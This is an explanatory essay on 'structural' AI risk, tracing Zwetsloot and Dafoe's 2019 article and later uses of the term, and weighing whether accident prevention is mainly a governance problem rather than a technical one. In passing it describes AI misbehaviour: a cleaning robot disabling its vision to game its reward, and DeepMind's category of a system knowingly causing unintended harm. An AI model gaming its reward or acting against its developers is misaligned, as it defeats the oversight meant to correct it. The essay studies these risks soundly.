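# Structural causes of AI accidents and the case for putting governance before technical safety

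## The 2019 article on accidents, misuse and structure

People try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence in two broad ways, through technical safety and governance. Technical safety is research and engineering to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. It includes alignment (getting a system to have the goals its makers want it to have), robustness (keeping it from failing catastrophically when errors or new circumstances arise) and testing. Governance is the set of norms, rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, inside companies, in states and between states. In *AI Governance*, the first chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe includes norms and behaviour from every part of society, not just government, so a company's rule about who may approve a system's release counts as governance.

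The relationship between technical safety and governance is less settled. An AI accident usually has a technical fault among its immediate causes, but the deadlines, management and competition that engineers work under can make a fault more likely or leave it unrepaired. Taking this reasoning further, someone may conclude that preventing accidents is fundamentally a governance problem, and that technical safety should therefore rank below governance. Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), although they concluded only that technical work is not sufficient on its own.

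### Accidents and misuse

By early 2019, people commonly divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is the chance of harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended, whether or not anyone was negligent. A typical case is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse risk is the chance of harm from people using AI unethically. The clearest cases involve malice, such as faking a video to disrupt an election or turning a drone that can navigate and recognise targets into a mobile bomb.

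Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out a research programme for the accident half of this division. They described an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They said this can happen because the designer wrote down the wrong objective, because checking the right objective takes too many resources to do often, or because the system learned from poor data or with too limited a model. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to clean faster, disable its own vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess, or put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop. They remarked that public discussion often uses "AI safety" to mean the mitigation of accident risk, and they listed abuse and policy separately among related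 topics near the end of the paper.

Misuse received its own long report two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Dafoe was one of its 26 authors, and it grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They distinguished it from AI safety, which they took to be about unintended harm. They excluded threats that come from the interaction of several actors, none of them malicious, though they called these threats "real, important, and urgent". For example, competing groups might race to the bottom on safety, or a conflict might spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act faster and faster. Dafoe returned to such threats a year later with Zwetsloot.

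### The authors and their readers

Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale and a research fellow at Georgetown University. He was also affiliated with the Center for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His biography at CSET, a Georgetown centre for research on security and technology, also lists earlier work at OpenAI. Allan Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford and directed the Center for the Governance of AI. The two thanked OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute for institutional support.

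Dafoe had come to AI from the study of war and of technological determinism, the view that technology drives history more than human choices do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours after he had moved to Google DeepMind, he said he was drawn to the subject because he had come to think that history is more than the sum of everybody's efforts, since a social system sometimes cancels out an effort and sometimes amplifies it. Germany and Japan, for instance, returned to their prewar paths of economic growth within a decade of the devastation of the Second World War. He also recalled a saying that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it, and replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". The 2019 article applies much the same outlook to AI.

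The article appeared on 11 February 2019 in Lawfare, a non-profit national security publication for policymakers, practitioners and general readers. By then, governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, the US Congress had created a commission on AI and national security, and the Pentagon had asked an advisory body for ethical principles. Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that these initiatives would address too narrow a range of problems with too limited a set of solutions. Their short essay relies on historical and hypothetical examples, without data or a formal model.

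### The last step in a causal chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's central complaint is that both older perspectives tend to examine only the last step in the chain of causes that leads to a harm, whether that is the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Policy then concentrates on the same step. Governments and companies write ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish culpable individuals to deter others. The chain is often much longer, and policy could make a difference at more points along it.

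Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore propose adding a structural perspective, which examines how incentives and surroundings shape what people do with AI, and how AI in turn changes those surroundings. The term comes from social science, where "structure" means the environment and incentives within which people act and "agency" means what a particular person or group does. They contrast the perspectives by asking what would have had to be different to prevent the harm. From the misuse perspective, it is the motives, incentives or access of a malicious individual, and from the accident perspective, it is the patience, competence or caution of an engineer. In both cases, better behaviour by one agent would have lowered the risk considerably. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would have little effect on the level of risk.

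They use the analogy of an avalanche. One can ask which event set it off, but it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post that the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone collaborated on, explains why. If many people are on a steep slope and any of them could start the avalanche, stopping one person achieves little. Preventing it would mean stopping all of them, which is probably very hard. Making people walk on gentler ground could do more. The post defines structural causes as incentives that make people more likely to act harmfully even when they are competent and well-meaning.

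In *AI Governance*, an essay on research priorities, Dafoe (2020) made the same point using the combustion engine. The engine contributed to urban sprawl, fast offensive warfare, strategic bombing and climate change, but it is hard to blame any of these on the negligence or ill will of one person or group. He wrote that the accident and misuse perspectives place responsibility on somebody who could have averted the harm by being more careful, more capable or better motivated, usually right before the system was deployed or used. It is also hard to identify such a moment for the engine. He still held that good governance of AI needs the accident and misuse perspectives as well as the structural one.

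### How AI changes the surroundings in which people decide

The article divides the structural perspective into two questions. The first is whether AI could change political, social and economic conditions in ways that pressure decision-makers, even sensible and well-intentioned ones, to make costly or risky choices.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduce the idea with the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the railways helped to cause the war and to widen it. Armies mobilised by train, and the train schedules interlocked, so a government had to decide quickly and could not mobilise only part of its army. That left little room for caution among leaders who, as many scholars argue, acted largely out of defensive motives and uncertainty about their rivals. The trains worked as intended, and no one had to misuse them to produce this effect. Zwetsloot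 and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still argue over how much the railways mattered. They use the case to illustrate a kind of mechanism, and their argument does not depend on this interpretation of the war.

After the railway example, the article turns to questions one could ask about any new technology, such as whether it makes defensive and offensive actions harder to tell apart, whether it produces capabilities that spread easily and have both civilian and military uses, and whether it increases uncertainty or misunderstanding. A new technology may also create trade-offs between private gain and public harm or between a system's safety and its performance, or bring a competition closer to winner-take-all.

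In 2019, analysts had worked out this kind of concern most clearly for nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on a secure second-strike capability, meaning that a state that suffers a nuclear attack keeps enough weapons, and enough control over them, to retaliate. States protect this capability with submarines and missiles that an enemy cannot find. AI, combined with other new technologies, could improve data collection and processing enough for some states to track those forces closely and perhaps destroy them. A state that fears losing its weapons then has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. The war that followed might involve no AI in the fighting, but AI would have made it more likely by changing what each side feared. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is, and offer it as an illustration that deserves careful attention.

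Cyber operations raise a similar worry. Many analysts expected AI to strengthen attack more than defence in computer networks. States already have a strong incentive to get inside one another's networks before any conflict, a problem scholars call the "cybersecurity dilemma". A greater advantage for the attacker would increase that incentive and the pressure to escalate quickly in a crisis. Outside security, the article points to markets that become monopolies because AI favours large firms, employers who replace workers because machines have become a better investment, and the erosion of privacy as personal data become easier to collect and sell. All of these harms can occur without an accident or obvious misuse.

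### How surroundings change what people do with AI

The second question is whether, conversely, existing political, social and economic conditions cause some of the risks from AI, including risks that look at first like simple accidents or misuse. This question matters more than the first for preventing accidents. In its main example, the article traces the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 partly to career and market pressures on the people who built the car.

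Within a country, they write, institutions often change such pressures. Legislatures, agencies and courts create regulation and specify who is liable for what, in ways that everyone concerned knows about and accepts, even if begrudgingly. In practice, the biggest obstacle tends to be that regulators lack resources and competence.

The problem is harder between countries, the authors concede. States would also need a competent regulator, but there is no legitimate authority above them to put even a good regulatory scheme into effect. For example, Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons carry a significant risk of accidents. He still expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If his counterparts elsewhere reason as he did, each state may end up with weapons it considers unsafe,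 because it expects the others to have them.

Competition is only one source of such trouble in Dafoe's account. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of slides from the same year, credits the idea of structural risks to the article with Zwetsloot and lists eight structural sources of risk:

- The harms and benefits of AI are diffuse.
- Uncertainty is high.
- The problem is dynamic and moves fast.
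- Some achievements are irreversible.
- Responsibility is unclear.
- The technology is dual-use and broadly available.
- The subject is highly technical.
- Developers and states have competitive incentives.

Near the beginning, the slides list the same eight items, in the same order, as reasons why governing AI will not be easy. On this view, the conditions that produce structural risk also make that risk harder to deal with.

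### The two recommendations

The article ends with two proposals for work that could start at once. The first is to involve a wider range of people in thinking about AI policy. Those who worried about misuse were already learning from fields such as biotechnology, where research can also be used for harm, and those who worried about accidents turned to machine learning scientists and engineers. Many initiatives also included ethicists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want social scientists and historians to join them, because much of their work is about how bad outcomes such as climate change, segregation and war can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. They concede that social scientists had been slow to pay attention to AI, with some notable exceptions, especially in economics, and that they would have to work closely with technical experts to understand what the systems can do.

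The second proposal is to spend more time creating or adapting collective norms and institutions. Many projects of the period focused on a single company or country. The authors consider this appropriate for a problem such as accidental bias in an algorithm, but they think many other significant risks cannot be addressed by anyone acting alone. Where a situation encourages risky action, they think that getting everyone to change together is frequently the policy that works best, and that in some cases nothing else will work.

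The authors acknowledge that this is difficult. The parties need a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor those lines, and political means to punish whoever crosses them. Even then, they may fail. It is also very hard to predict how a technology will change a society, so policymakers may not have firm answers to the structural questions when they need them. The authors see these difficulties as a reason to begin early, in what they describe as a time of relative calm, so that governments do not have to work out how to deliberate during an emergency.

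They cite two agreements as encouragement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In both cases nations held off the destabilising effects of a technology "at least for a while", and they did so the first time in the middle of the Cold War. They suggest that such cooperation becomes possible when leaders see that the risk is collective and that rivals can also gain from reducing it.

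Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the article in a section on structural risks. The paper treats these risks as separate from misuse and from failures of the AI system itself. It leaves them out of its scope on the grounds that a single technical solution to most of them is unlikely and that what counts as a solution may be a matter for broader political discussion.

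## Three meanings of structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced structure as a perspective, but the closing paragraph of their article also refers to "structural causes" and "structural risks". Later writers used all three expressions and sometimes switched between them without saying so. The differences matter for accidents. Anyone can examine any accident from a structural perspective. A structural cause may contribute a great deal to one accident and very little to another. Some writers define structural risks as a separate class, which may contain hardly any ordinary accidents.

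A hypothetical case helps distinguish the meanings. A firm has built an AI agent that helps run a power grid, and its engineers want two more months of testing. A rival is about to launch a similar product, so the firm releases the agent at once. The agent sends too much current through a transmission line that needs maintenance, the line burns out, and a city loses power. The skipped tests would have revealed the fault.

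### A perspective on any risk

Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* with Jess Whittlestone because they had seen people use the term "structural risk" for somewhat different ideas. They had also been confused about where structural risk began and ended, especially when developers have an incentive to skimp on safety mechanisms. They thought loose usage was harmless if a writer only wanted to show that technology can hurt people without malice or incompetence. It causes trouble when someone wants to estimate what share of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) is structural, or how much effort structural risk deserves. They argue that if structure is a perspective, neither question makes sense, because one can examine any risk that way. They suggest asking instead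 how important structural causes are for a particular risk, and how much changing people's incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

Someone examining the power cut from this perspective would ask why the firm expected to lose so much by launching second, whether anyone could have made both firms finish their tests, and whether the grid's operator could tell a tested product from an untested one. Asking these questions may reveal remedies that an engineer looking for the fault would miss, such as a testing rule for both firms or liability for the damage.

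But similar questions would arise if the firm had no rival, because a monopolist also has budgets, deadlines and managers with careers to think about. An engineer can likewise look for a technical fault in any accident involving an AI system. Since both perspectives fit every such accident, the fact that one fits is no reason to prefer its remedies. "All accidents are structural" is therefore true in this sense, but it doesn't show whether governance or technical safety should come first.

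### A cause of varying importance

The claim that an accident had a structural cause is more informative, because it can be wrong, or right but unimportant. Competition explains a good deal about the power cut in the original case, but it would explain little if the firm had been years ahead of its rival and had finished its tests, but nobody had thought to check how the agent treats lines that need repair.

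Most real cases are probably mixed. One of Clarke and Whittlestone's examples is the spread of large language models that other people use to produce misinformation. Researchers may release the models because they need publications or a reputation, which is a structural cause, but the harm also requires malicious users. In more extreme stories, competent, well-meaning people hand over control to AI systems step by step because that is the only way to stay competitive, so the outcome is due almost entirely to incentives.

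Clarke later doubted whether the vocabulary of perspectives and categories was worth the trouble. Replying to a reader of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke wrote that things go wrong through malintent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that the main point is to take all of them into account. The same discussion contains a scale borrowed from law, which runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect) and negligence (a chance that should have been known) to pure accident. On this scale, the firm in the example was reckless if it knew that skipping the tests might lead to a power cut. Its rival's launch helps explain why it skipped them but doesn't make the decision less reckless.

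Even if a structural cause was present and important, governance may not be the best remedy. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of containing a serious fault and, if it does, there is a 50% chance that commercial pressure leads the firm to release it before anyone finds the fault. The chance of an accident is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Better engineering that halves the first number lowers the risk to 5%, and so does a rule or an agreement that halves the second. Each accident in this model has both a technical and a structural cause, and removing either would have prevented it. Which remedy deserves priority depends on how far each number can fall, at what cost, and whether changing one affects the other. For example, if engineers developed a test that took two days instead of two months, the rival's launch date would matter much less.

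This usage makes the ranking of technical safety and governance an empirical question, and the answer may differ between industries and types of accident. It also allows for structural causes that have little to do with rivals. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) locates such causes inside the organisations that build AI. "Normalization of deviance" means that an organisation gradually comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal. According to the paper, AI developers may be structurally predisposed to drift towards failure, even without negligence or malice. They can drift even when they complete all their safety processes, including internal reviews and model evaluations, because the same dynamics operate within those processes.

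If this is right, a rule that ended the race between the two firms would leave some of the structural causes in place. The paper draws its pattern from three past technological disasters. Such cases can show that the pattern was present when things went wrong, but to judge how strong a cause it is, we would also need to know how often organisations with the same pattern avoid disaster.

### A separate class of risks

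Clarke and Whittlestone said one could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warned that its boundaries would be vague. Writers before and after them have treated structural risks as a category, and they draw its boundaries in different places.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) takes the term from Zwetsloot and Dafoe. It counts only technical failures as accidents, and only direct misapplication of a system as misuse. Structural risks are those that do not quite fit either category and concern the broader impact of AI on society and its institutions. The paper's examples are joblessness, military conflict and threats to political and social institutions.

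Under these definitions, the power cut is an accident, and the rivalry behind it is not a structural risk. Askell and colleagues devote most of their attention to this kind of rivalry, although they use "structural risk" for something else. They argue that competition could lead companies to invest less in safety than they themselves would like. They describe this as a collective action problem, in which each company would prefer everyone to take more care but has reasons not to do so alone.

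The division into three soon came to be used as a list. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper on the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks as things that organisations need to manage, and cites the 2019 article for structural risks. A reader who met the term there would naturally assume that each risk belongs under only one heading.

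Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, goes further and divides structural risks into classes of their own. Kilian revised the paper in May 2025, and the revised version has three:

- Antecedent structural causes are conditions that exist before the AI system does harm and make the harm more likely. Developers' strong norm of publishing their work openly is one example, since it may spread unsafe models.
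- Antecedent AI system causes start from the technology. Kilian's main example is the algorithms that select content on social media, which many people believe have increased political polarisation.
- Deleterious feedback loops occur when social conditions and AI systems keep making each other worse. Kilian lists them separately because of their influence on escalation.

The power cut clearly fits Kilian's scheme, since one of the paper's examples of an antecedent structural cause is a competitor that, because of an economic or geopolitical race, releases an unsafe model before testing it thoroughly. But a category that includes such cases is very wide. Kilian calls structural risks a distinct category and also writes that "most AI risks have structural underpinnings", which is a statement about causes. Kilian also argues that races and similar dynamics are a more pressing near-term challenge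 to international security than accidents or bad actors. The paper supports this comparison with historical examples and a research agenda of scenarios and simulations, but no measurements yet.

Google DeepMind's researchers drew a much tighter boundary. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they group severe risks into four areas according to the kind of remedy each needs:

| Area | What happens | Main source of the risk |
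|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | The world is complex |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems interact and produce harm | Incentives, culture and similar conditions |

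The DeepMind researchers, including Dafoe, add a counterfactual test for structural risks. A harm counts as structural if nobody could have prevented it simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The test turns the 2019 article's starting assumption about single agents into a condition that a harm must meet.

The power cut does not meet the condition. It would not have happened if the firm had waited two months, or if a control had blocked dangerous loads. In the researchers' own, almost identical example of a mistake, an agent burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce mistakes drastically. In most ordinary accidents with a faulty product, too, a more careful release or a better safeguard would have stopped the particular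 harm, however strong the pressure on the people involved.

The test can give a different result for many accidents than for one. If ten firms rush out similar agents and several cities lose power, patience at one firm would have prevented only the power cut that firm caused. Each accident on its own is then a mistake, but the high rate of accidents across the industry is a structural risk. Anyone applying the test therefore needs to state which harm they mean.

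The word "structural" can also imply that no one in particular is to blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, commented on this under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a 2023 forum post. He observed that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggested to him that the problem lay in the structure and that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The DeepMind paper's overview of the four areas likewise describes structural risks as harms where no single agent is at fault. But agents can be at fault for a harm that none of them could have prevented alone. All ten firms in the example may be reckless, even though none of them could have lowered the industry's accident rate by itself.

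The researchers leave structural risks outside the paper's scope, partly because the remedies often require new norms or institutions, but they think technical work helps. If models can be aligned to any chosen target, for instance, regulators could require them to meet standards that are hard to state exactly. The researchers also see a role for governance in misuse and misalignment, where they describe technical solutions as only half of the picture, and they want broad agreement on safety standards so that competition does not lead to a race to the bottom. They warn that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and recommend combining remedies when a case belongs to more than one.

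An argument about accidents can easily go wrong by switching between these meanings. Every accident is structural if the term refers to a perspective, and the DeepMind researchers believe that structural risks, as they define the class, often require new norms or institutions. It does not follow that every accident requires them, because their class leaves out harms that one firm could have prevented. Claims about how much risk is structural can involve the same mistake. Kilian cites Clarke and the AI researcher David Krueger for the view that most AI risks are inherently structural, but Clarke and Whittlestone had argued that such proportions make no sense when structure is a perspective.

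### Competitive dynamics in a risk database and an expert survey

Two recent projects avoid some of this difficulty by listing competition itself as a risk. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. One subdomain, "competitive dynamics", covers developers or states that race to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. It falls under socioeconomic and environmental harm, alongside inequality and the concentration of power. A system's lack of robustness falls under safety, failures and limitations. The competitive pressure behind the power cut is therefore in a different domain from the system's fault, although the researchers acknowledge that a risk may span several domains.

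Slattery and colleagues also classified the risks by cause, and found that the frameworks attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. These are percentages of entries in documents, not of accidents, and each entry counts equally however likely or severe the harm. The classification also has no separate heading for incentives. They acknowledge that assigning each risk to a human or an AI is a simplification, since many risks arise from the interaction between them.

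Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, then asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge the same 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can revise their answers in later rounds. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics.

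The experts first assumed that organisations and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks. On that assumption, competitive dynamics had a mean severity of 3.49, level at the top with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6%, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, though the margins of error overlap. When they assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, while the other two fell to 12%.

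This might mean that experts consider races easier to restrain than dangerous capabilities. One expert suggested that developers could form a mutual insurance company and police one another through it, but was less certain about competition between countries. Saeri and colleagues are more cautious about the large reductions, because risks with high initial scores also had more room to fall and the study's design cannot separate the explanations. They left each expert to imagine what the pragmatic efforts would be, and did not ask which measures would work. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and the researchers note that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

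The subdomains also overlap, so experts can count the same harm more than once. One expert, commenting on competitive dynamics, mentioned suicides after conversations with chatbots and considered competition a major factor in the chatbots' behavior. A comment on a different subdomain, the loss of human agency, also mentions suicides but links them to reliance on AI for emotional support. The power cut could similarly raise the scores for both competitive dynamics and lack of robustness. The survey is good evidence that specialists take competition between developers very seriously, but its ranking cannot show what proportion of accidents competition causes, or whether a common rule would prevent more of them than better testing.

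## The argument that accident prevention is a governance problem

To get from structural causes to a low rank for technical safety, someone has to make several separate claims about accidents. The strongest version of the argument has four premises:

1. Competition and career pressure lead competent developers to accept safety risks.
2. Better safety techniques do not cure this, because developers leave them unused or trade them for performance.
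3. A change in one developer's behaviour leaves the risk about the same.
4. Few serious accidents would remain if developers had the right incentives.

All four are empirical claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the others.

### The case for each premise

Premise 1 can hold even if competition makes some products safer. A reader of Dafoe's 2020 essay on AI governance pointed out that carmakers advertise safety because buyers will pay for it. Dafoe replied that he meant safety beyond what helps a developer win. He measured competitive pressure by how much a developer's chance of winning rises when it invests more and its rivals' investment stays the same. This pressure is close to zero for a developer far ahead or far behind, and it can be high when two developers are nearly level. The reader also thought competition would be a problem only where an unsafe system harms third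 parties. Dafoe agreed that such harm can make a race much worse, but he held that people can rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up.

David Krueger supported premise 2 with an argument he called the "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system is of little use, so nobody has a reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system starts doing valuable things while its makers still don't know how it does them or whether to trust it, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge. In a short talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) imagined a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars and had a one in a million chance of killing everybody. The developer would collect all of the profit and bear only a tiny share of the risk. On this account, partial progress in technical safety can raise the risk before it lowers it. Andrew Critch (2024) noted in *Safety isn't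 safety without a social model* that companies quickly adopt any technique that makes AI do what they want, because it helps them ship products faster. If a tool let the firm in the power-grid example find faults twice as fast, the firm might likewise launch in half the time, with as many faults as before.

The same example illustrates premise 3. Suppose the firm takes the time to finish its tests. The city still wants an agent for its grid, so it may buy one from the rival, which has skipped its own tests, and the rival's agent then causes the power cut. This would be a failure of unilateral restraint, in which one developer slows down or takes more care while its rivals remain free not to. But the premise depends on the rival taking the firm's place. If the city keeps its old equipment until the firm is ready, the firm's delay prevents the accident.

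Premise 4 is the most ambitious, and it can be read in two ways. The first is that developers already know how to prevent most serious accidents and would do so if nothing discouraged them. The second is that developers with the right incentives would pay for research and eventually find out how. On the second reading, technical safety research prevents the accidents, and governance gets that research funded and used. The argument for ranking technical safety low therefore depends on the first reading.

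### Three conclusions and what they need

The most modest conclusion is that technical work alone is not enough to prevent accidents, which requires only premise 1 and a weak form of premise 2. If developers under pressure sometimes don't use a good technique, inventing more techniques won't prevent every accident. This would be true even if most accidents were unrelated to incentives.

It is much harder to show that accident prevention is fundamentally a governance problem. Premises 1 and 2 would have to hold for most serious accidents, and premise 4 would also have to be true. Otherwise, even a perfectly motivated developer would not know how to prevent many accidents.

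Premise 3 narrows the kind of governance needed to a common rule, meaning a limit or duty that binds every competing developer at once. If one firm could lower the risk by changing its own release policy, that would also be governance. The premise also counts against safety work that stays inside one company, but not against published research that every developer can use.

The remaining conclusion is that technical safety should rank below governance. This subordination can mean three things:

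- **As an explanation of accidents.** Incentives account for more accidents than gaps in technical knowledge do. This is close to the claim that accident prevention is at bottom governance, and needs the same premises.
- **As a part of governance.** Technical safety is one of the means by which institutions control AI. Whether this is true depends mostly on definitions. In his handbook chapter, Dafoe lists the control and alignment of AI among four clusters of risk that motivate the field of AI governance, next to great-power war. Dafoe, in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides, has a narrower definition, on which the problem is to devise global norms, policies and institutions. Alignment research fits easily inside the wide definition and less easily inside the narrow one, but its value is the same either way.
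- **As a claim on effort and money.** The next researcher or the next dollar should go to governance. This needs a further premise about how much extra effort would achieve in each field.

The four premises do not establish this further one. Suppose bad incentives explain 90 of every 100 serious accidents, and missing technical knowledge explains the other ten. A donor can pay for a campaign with a 1% chance of securing a rule that prevents all 90, or for research that is certain to prevent two of the ten. The campaign would prevent 0.9 accidents on average, so the research is the better choice. If the campaign had a 5% chance, it would prevent 4.5 on average and be the better choice, even though incentives would still explain 90% of the accidents.

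### How far the 2019 article goes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept premise 1, as their account of the Uber crash shows. They also accept a weak form of premise 2, since they write that technical investments "are not sufficient by themselves" and that reducing risk "also requires altering structural pressures". But they allow that more engineers, or more capable ones, "might have helped" at Uber, which suggests they think technical effort can achieve something even under competitive pressure.

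The article takes premise 3 as a starting assumption, with two qualifications. It supposes that in "many situations" a change in one agent's behaviour would "basically" leave the risk unchanged. It does not estimate how many accidents happen in such situations.

Premise 4 is absent from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument. They give a few examples of accident risks that existing structures help to cause, but incentives could still have played little part in many other accidents.

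They come closest to ranking governance above technical safety when they describe coordinated change as "often the most, and sometimes the only" effective direction for policy. This claim applies where the structure of a situation "encourages or impels risky action", and they do not claim that every situation is like this. They also seem to be comparing coordinated action with policies aimed at the last step in the causal chain, such as ethical guidelines. They do not compare it with research on alignment or robustness. One of their conditions for effective norms is a technical means of monitoring compliance, which engineers would have to provide.

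They twice ask analysts to "complement" the older perspectives with a structural one, and they describe safety as "not just a technical challenge but also a political one". They conclude only that technical work is not sufficient, and they do not subordinate technical safety to governance in any of the three senses.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, from the four premises to the conclusion that technical safety deserves lower priority, so it is best treated as an inference that readers may draw from the article. Even harsh critics of technical safety often conclude only that it is not enough. *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article in *Science*, calls the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate". An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, warns that attempts to program safety into models "will not suffice" and offer only a "safety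 veneer". A few writers have gone further than Zwetsloot and Dafoe on particular steps of the argument.

### Dafoe's 2020 essay and Shah's comparison

An analogy in Dafoe's 2020 essay seems to favour governance. He wrote that someone who wants to prevent cancer may achieve more through policies that reduce smoking than by investing in chemotherapy. Likewise, working on the conditions that make an AI disaster more likely can be as important as working on its immediate cause.

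But Dafoe did not put technical safety second, and called for a "broad and diverse portfolio" of work. He thought work on competition and work on AI safety are sometimes substitutes, because progress on either reduces the need for the other, but that at other times each makes the other more useful. For example, better technical methods of verification could make it easier for countries to coordinate.

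He also argued that priorities depend on a forecast the four premises leave out, which is where the danger will come from. The more someone expects the danger to come from a single system far more intelligent than people, especially one that improves itself rapidly and soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on AI safety and on the few groups likely to build such a system. If the danger comes from many systems, or from AI's gradual effects on economies and armies, the work has to be broader and needs more social scientists and policymakers.

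Rohin Shah summarised the essay in issue 118 of the Alignment Newsletter and then made the comparison that the claim on effort and money requires. He asked what someone with technical skills in computer science should work on, and considered three things:

- **Importance.** He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failures of intent alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what its user wants) at 10%, if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing about it. He was inclined to give structural risks a similar weight.
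- **Neglect.** Within the effective altruism community, he thought, intent alignment received perhaps ten to 100 times as much effort as governance and the problems of many interacting systems.
- **Tractability.** He expected a unit of work to go further on intent alignment, which he saw as a single technical problem with much less uncertainty. Structural risks would require a great deal of new expertise in many fields.

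Shah was "pretty uncertain" whether to recommend governance or technical work to a person equally suited to both, and leaned towards governance for generalists. His figures are his own rough judgements from 2020, but he shows that someone can consider structural risks about as important as alignment failures without concluding that technical work should come second.

The same issue covers a podcast in which Critch gave a very different reason to put alignment second. He argued that companies have strong incentives to make one AI system serve one user well, so this problem will not be neglected, but that nobody has a similar incentive to prevent harms that emerge when many people and systems interact. His argument is in tension with premise 1, because he expects incentives to produce a kind of safety work that they would discourage if the structural argument is right. Anyone who uses both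 arguments has to say which safety problems each one covers.

Critch's co-author on the report behind the podcast, evidently Krueger, disagreed with him in the comments. He thought economic incentives would not get alignment solved well enough or soon enough. Shah replied that his own 10% estimate came from this possibility.

### Krueger, Byrnes and the manual

Krueger came closer to premise 4 in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thought that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expected developers to deploy AI recklessly, which he considered the default for any technology that can seriously harm outsiders, unless regulation prevents it. He wrote that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He described the post as "quick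 thoughts" in its title, and it concerns existential risk, not accidents in general. He did not estimate how much of the risk would remain if incentives improved.

Shah objected that the word "structural" seems to excuse everyone, and Krueger conceded that there was a rhetorical case against it. But he worried that the alternative leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

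Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, pressed Krueger on whether this left any separate role for technical knowledge. Byrnes had drawn a chart about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, that distinguished having a manual for building AGI safely from getting everyone to follow it. Krueger thought the chart was misleading because it assumed that people would write a manual or should try to, when they could instead agree not to build dangerous systems at all. He also objected that it listed coordination problems separately from whether everyone follows the manual, since getting everyone to follow it is itself a coordination problem.

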